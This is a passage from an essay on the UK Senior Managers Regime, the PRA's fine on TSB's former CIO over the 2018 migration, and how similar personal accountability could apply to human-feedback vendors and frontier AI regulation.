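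Lord Stevenson, the former chairman of the failed bank HBOS, gave the commission an example of the first excuse when he said that a part-time chairman could not have known in detail what the corporate division was doing. The Conversation's *London's bad bankers thrown into the lions' den* notes that Peter Cummings, who had run that division, was then the only person the authorities had officially punished over the British banking collapse.

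The regulators were also timid. A witness who had written a report on their conduct told the Treasury Committee that enforcement staff worried about losing cases against senior bankers and, before investigating, asked whether they would win.

The commission proposed assigning the most important responsibilities in each bank to specific senior people, according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013). The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, put this into practice in three main ways:

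- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for.
- Each firm keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how these duties fit together and who reports to whom.
- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules.

The regime is enforced by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Neither regulator has to show that a manager ordered the wrongdoing, which the plaintiffs who sued Mark Zuckerberg had difficulty showing. But they can't penalize a manager just for holding the job, because a manager who took reasonable steps has done her duty even if those steps failed.

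### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran its accounts on computers belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move the accounts to a new version of Sabadell's own system. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build, test and run the new system. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run SABIS's Spanish company.

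TSB moved its customers' data over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why, five years later, it personally fined Carlos Abarca, who was TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move.

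Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and the bank's responsibilities map made him accountable for building it and carrying it out. His name was also listed next to the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. TSB had divided responsibility for outsourcing between two senior managers, and his part was the relationship with SABIS, so he could hardly argue that SABIS was somebody else's concern.

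SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. Eleven provided critical or important functions, and SABIS considered four of those critical to the migration. TSB had plenty of warning that it knew too little about the subcontractors.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | A report that Abarca helped to write found faults in services TSB had already moved. The bank's risk staff told the board that TSB could not understand its full exposure to SABIS and the subcontractors. |
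| February 2018 | SABIS had still not finished its system for managing suppliers. |
| 5 April 2018 | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected no cause for concern from the remaining tests, and that three of the four critical subcontractors were confident. It had asked them only the day before. |
| 10 April 2018 | The fourth confirmation arrived, on the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. |
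| 17 April 2018 | Abarca assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared, and wrote: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." |

All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA described the assurances as partly "statements of good intention or expectations" rather than statements of fact. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter after the remaining tests were finished, or check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter, and the board relied on his paragraph. He had also not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the earlier services.

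The PRA set the fine at 15% of his income of about £777,000 in the last full tax year before the failure. A 30% discount for settling reduced the fine from £116,600 to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It also fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million for settling. Including the FCA's penalty, the bank paid about £48.5 million, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action for breach of the Senior*.

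Some facts count in Abarca's favour. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, SABIS was contractually responsible for its subcontractors, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the project. The executive committee had also made the key decisions together. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

The PRA fined him for not finding out whether SABIS was ready, which was his job, and for giving colleagues an assurance that he had not checked properly. It said that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities." It did not fine him for the whole committee's decision to go ahead. A director who relied on him had a reasonable excuse that he himself lacked.

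### The same checks for human feedback

Suppose an AI developer makes one executive responsible for human feedback. Her statement of responsibilities covers the vendors that supply raters, the rating guidelines and the rule for combining raters' judgments. Before the company releases a medical chatbot, she could ask the questions that Abarca should have asked.

| What the PRA expected at TSB | What the executive would ask |
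|---|---|
| Know the risks that subcontractors bring | Which staffing firms supply the people who rate medical answers, and who checks their qualifications? |
| Reassess the supplier after early problems | After a bad batch of ratings, did anyone find out why, or did we only send it back? |
| Distinguish facts from expectations | How many medical ratings came from people with medical training, as opposed to how many the vendor promised? |
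| Challenge the supplier's assurance | Do pharmacists we hired ourselves agree with a random sample of the ratings? |
| Bring old assurances up to date | Have the raters, the guidelines or the time limits changed since the last check? |
| Give the board the evidence | Will the people who approve the release see the vendor's caveats and the raters' objections? |

The sample does not need to be large. If 1% of the ratings approve dangerous advice, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time.

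The guidelines need a different check, because the developer writes them and can't blame a supplier for them. The executive can't read every line with equal care, but she can read the rules that raters query most often. She should know who approved each of those rules, and whether for legal, safety or other reasons. She can also follow one rater's question through the vendor to see whether anyone at her own company answered it. For an instruction like Google's not to skip specialised questions, she would ask how many ratings came with a note saying the rater didn't know the subject, then check what the engineers did with those ratings.

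For aggregation, she could ask the engineers for a list of the medical questions on which a second rule would change the winning answer, and a list of the answers that passed even though every rater would have rejected them. An executive with no training in statistics can understand both lists. If the question about blood-pressure tablets appears on one of them, she can ask a doctor before the model learns from it.

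If she made these checks and a harmful answer still got through, she would have a good defence. Without them, she would be relying on the vendor much as Abarca relied on SABIS.

The comparison has limits. Customers noticed TSB's failure almost immediately, whereas a flaw in a training signal may go unnoticed for months. Abarca had also failed to ensure that TSB followed the PRA's existing rules on outsourcing. Naming an executive responsible for human feedback would identify whom to ask, but she would have no comparable rules to follow. A regulator would first have to write them, including what counts as a reasonable check on a rating vendor.

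### Few penalties after ten years

The regime has produced few penalties like Abarca's. An early count in Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* found that the FCA had opened 64 investigations and taken action in one. The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808. According to JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined*, this was only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

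Some prominent cases concerned honesty with the regulator rather than supervision. The FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, the chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for not telling it about significant tax issues (Financial Reporter, *FCA fines senior manager £350,000 for SMCR breach*). Showing that a manager withheld a fact is much easier than showing that they should have questioned a supplier more closely. Such fines offer little guidance on how closely an executive must examine a vendor's work.

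The FCA opened 11 investigations into senior managers in 2023, one in the first ten months of 2024, and seven between November 2024 and July 2025, according to *A View From The Exchange* (2025) by the law firm Ashurst. Ashurst suspected that the last seven involved managers at smaller firms. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* puts open investigations at about 0.02% of senior manager posts.

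The FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million in the year to March 2026, up from 13 individuals the year before, according to its *Enforcement data*. These totals cover all FCA enforcement, including market abuse, so they don't show that the regime caught more negligent managers.

A low number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators seldom act. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reports that people in the industry generally think the regime has clarified responsibilities and improved governance, but that it may not have made it easier to penalise individuals. By May 2026 the regulators had brought no case under the Duty of Responsibility, the power designed to hold a manager accountable when a firm breaks the rules in the area they run. The regime was extended to most financial firms in December 2019, so researchers could better test whether it prevents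 serious failures by comparing how often similar firms had them before and after it applied.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and reluctant candidates

Lawyers objected to the plan from the start. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued that it was unfair to punish individuals when boards usually take the key decisions together, especially if managers had to prove their innocence. The government dropped that requirement before the regime began, so the regulator now has to show that a manager did not take reasonable steps.

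Scapegoating remains a worry, since a company may be happy to let one executive take the blame for a shared failure. A map gives that executive some protection because it also records her colleagues' responsibilities. No such map existed when Cummings was the only banker the authorities had punished, so vague responsibilities don't protect people from becoming scapegoats. The regulator should also keep penalising the firm, as it did with TSB, and be willing to investigate people senior to the first executive named.

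TSB's documents support the objection about paperwork. The memorandum recommending the migration was 972 pages long, and the executives' written assurances were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The board still did not learn from these documents that SABIS's confirmation was partly a forecast. An executive who fears a fine may collect even more signatures, but the PRA's criticism suggests that checking one test result after 17 April would have been more useful than another general assurance.

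Some critics also expected the regime to deter good candidates from senior jobs. *Commission on banking standards makes it harder to recruit new RBS chief* (Lee, 2013) raised this concern about one of Britain's largest banks. The low rate of investigation suggests that a careful manager has little to fear. But FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted an average of 62 months, and five years under suspicion could deter an innocent person more than a fine would.

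### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and the two regulators set out to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports on 58 responses to its consultation. Most of the criticism concerned the requirement that firms certify every year that staff below senior managers are fit for their jobs. Large firms described thousands of assessments that added little, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced these staff's sense of responsibility. Many respondents were firms that would save money from the change, which is a reason to treat their criticism with caution but not to dismiss it.

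The government intends to remove certification and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from statute, and let the regulators decide what should replace them. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The bill was still in the House of Commons in late November, as UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) shows.

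Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to statements and maps, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). That may suit a bank whose management changes slowly, but an AI developer can replace a vendor, rewrite its guidelines and release several models in six months. A similar rule for AI would need a shorter deadline or at least a dated internal record.

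### Rules for frontier AI

The British regime covers financial firms that use a chatbot, but not the company that trained it. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) mentions the FCA's interest in how senior managers can meet their duties as AI spreads. A bank executive may therefore have to explain why she trusted a model, while nobody at its developer has a similar duty to explain the ratings used to train it.

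The European Union's AI Act imposes duties and fines on the company that provides a general-purpose model, but does not require it to name an executive who answers for human feedback. The provider must document how it obtained and selected its training data and what it designed the model to optimise, and must give the authorities this documentation on request. Read broadly, these duties cover paid ratings and the reward that engineers build from them.

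The act also gives contractors more protection than most rules do, because it applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers people who work under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as its own employees. A rater at a vendor could therefore be protected if she reported a breach of the act, though she might not be if she reported a lawful but unwise instruction, such as one telling people without medical training to rate medical answers.

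The code of practice that accompanies the act comes closer to the British approach. If developers of the most powerful models sign it, they agree to define who at every level of the company, including executives, is responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from those models. The code is voluntary, the company chooses the people, and a regulator can't fine them personally under the act. An executive responsible for systemic risk might never look at the guidelines for ordinary medical questions.

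California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they make sure staff follow the plan. It doesn't require them to name an accountable individual. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A training signal that harmed patients one at a time would usually fall outside that definition. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A vendor's rater would not normally qualify, even if she was the first to notice a dangerous pattern.

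The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no regulator the power that the PRA used against Abarca.

Some developers have voluntarily named safety officers. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, had become its Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for making sure the company carried out its policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigned an internal group to advise on severe risks and left the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designated. Outsiders can learn more about who is responsible from either arrangement than from an account signed only with the company's name, such as OpenAI's after the GPT-4o update. But the companies wrote these policies for extreme dangers and can change them, and an officer answers mainly to the company that appointed him.

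A developer could apply the same idea to human feedback without new legislation. It could publish the name of the responsible executive and her statement of responsibilities, and give raters at every vendor a way to contact her office directly. To make her accountable to anyone outside the company, it would also have to let an independent body see the original ratings, question her about them and publish its findings without the company's consent.
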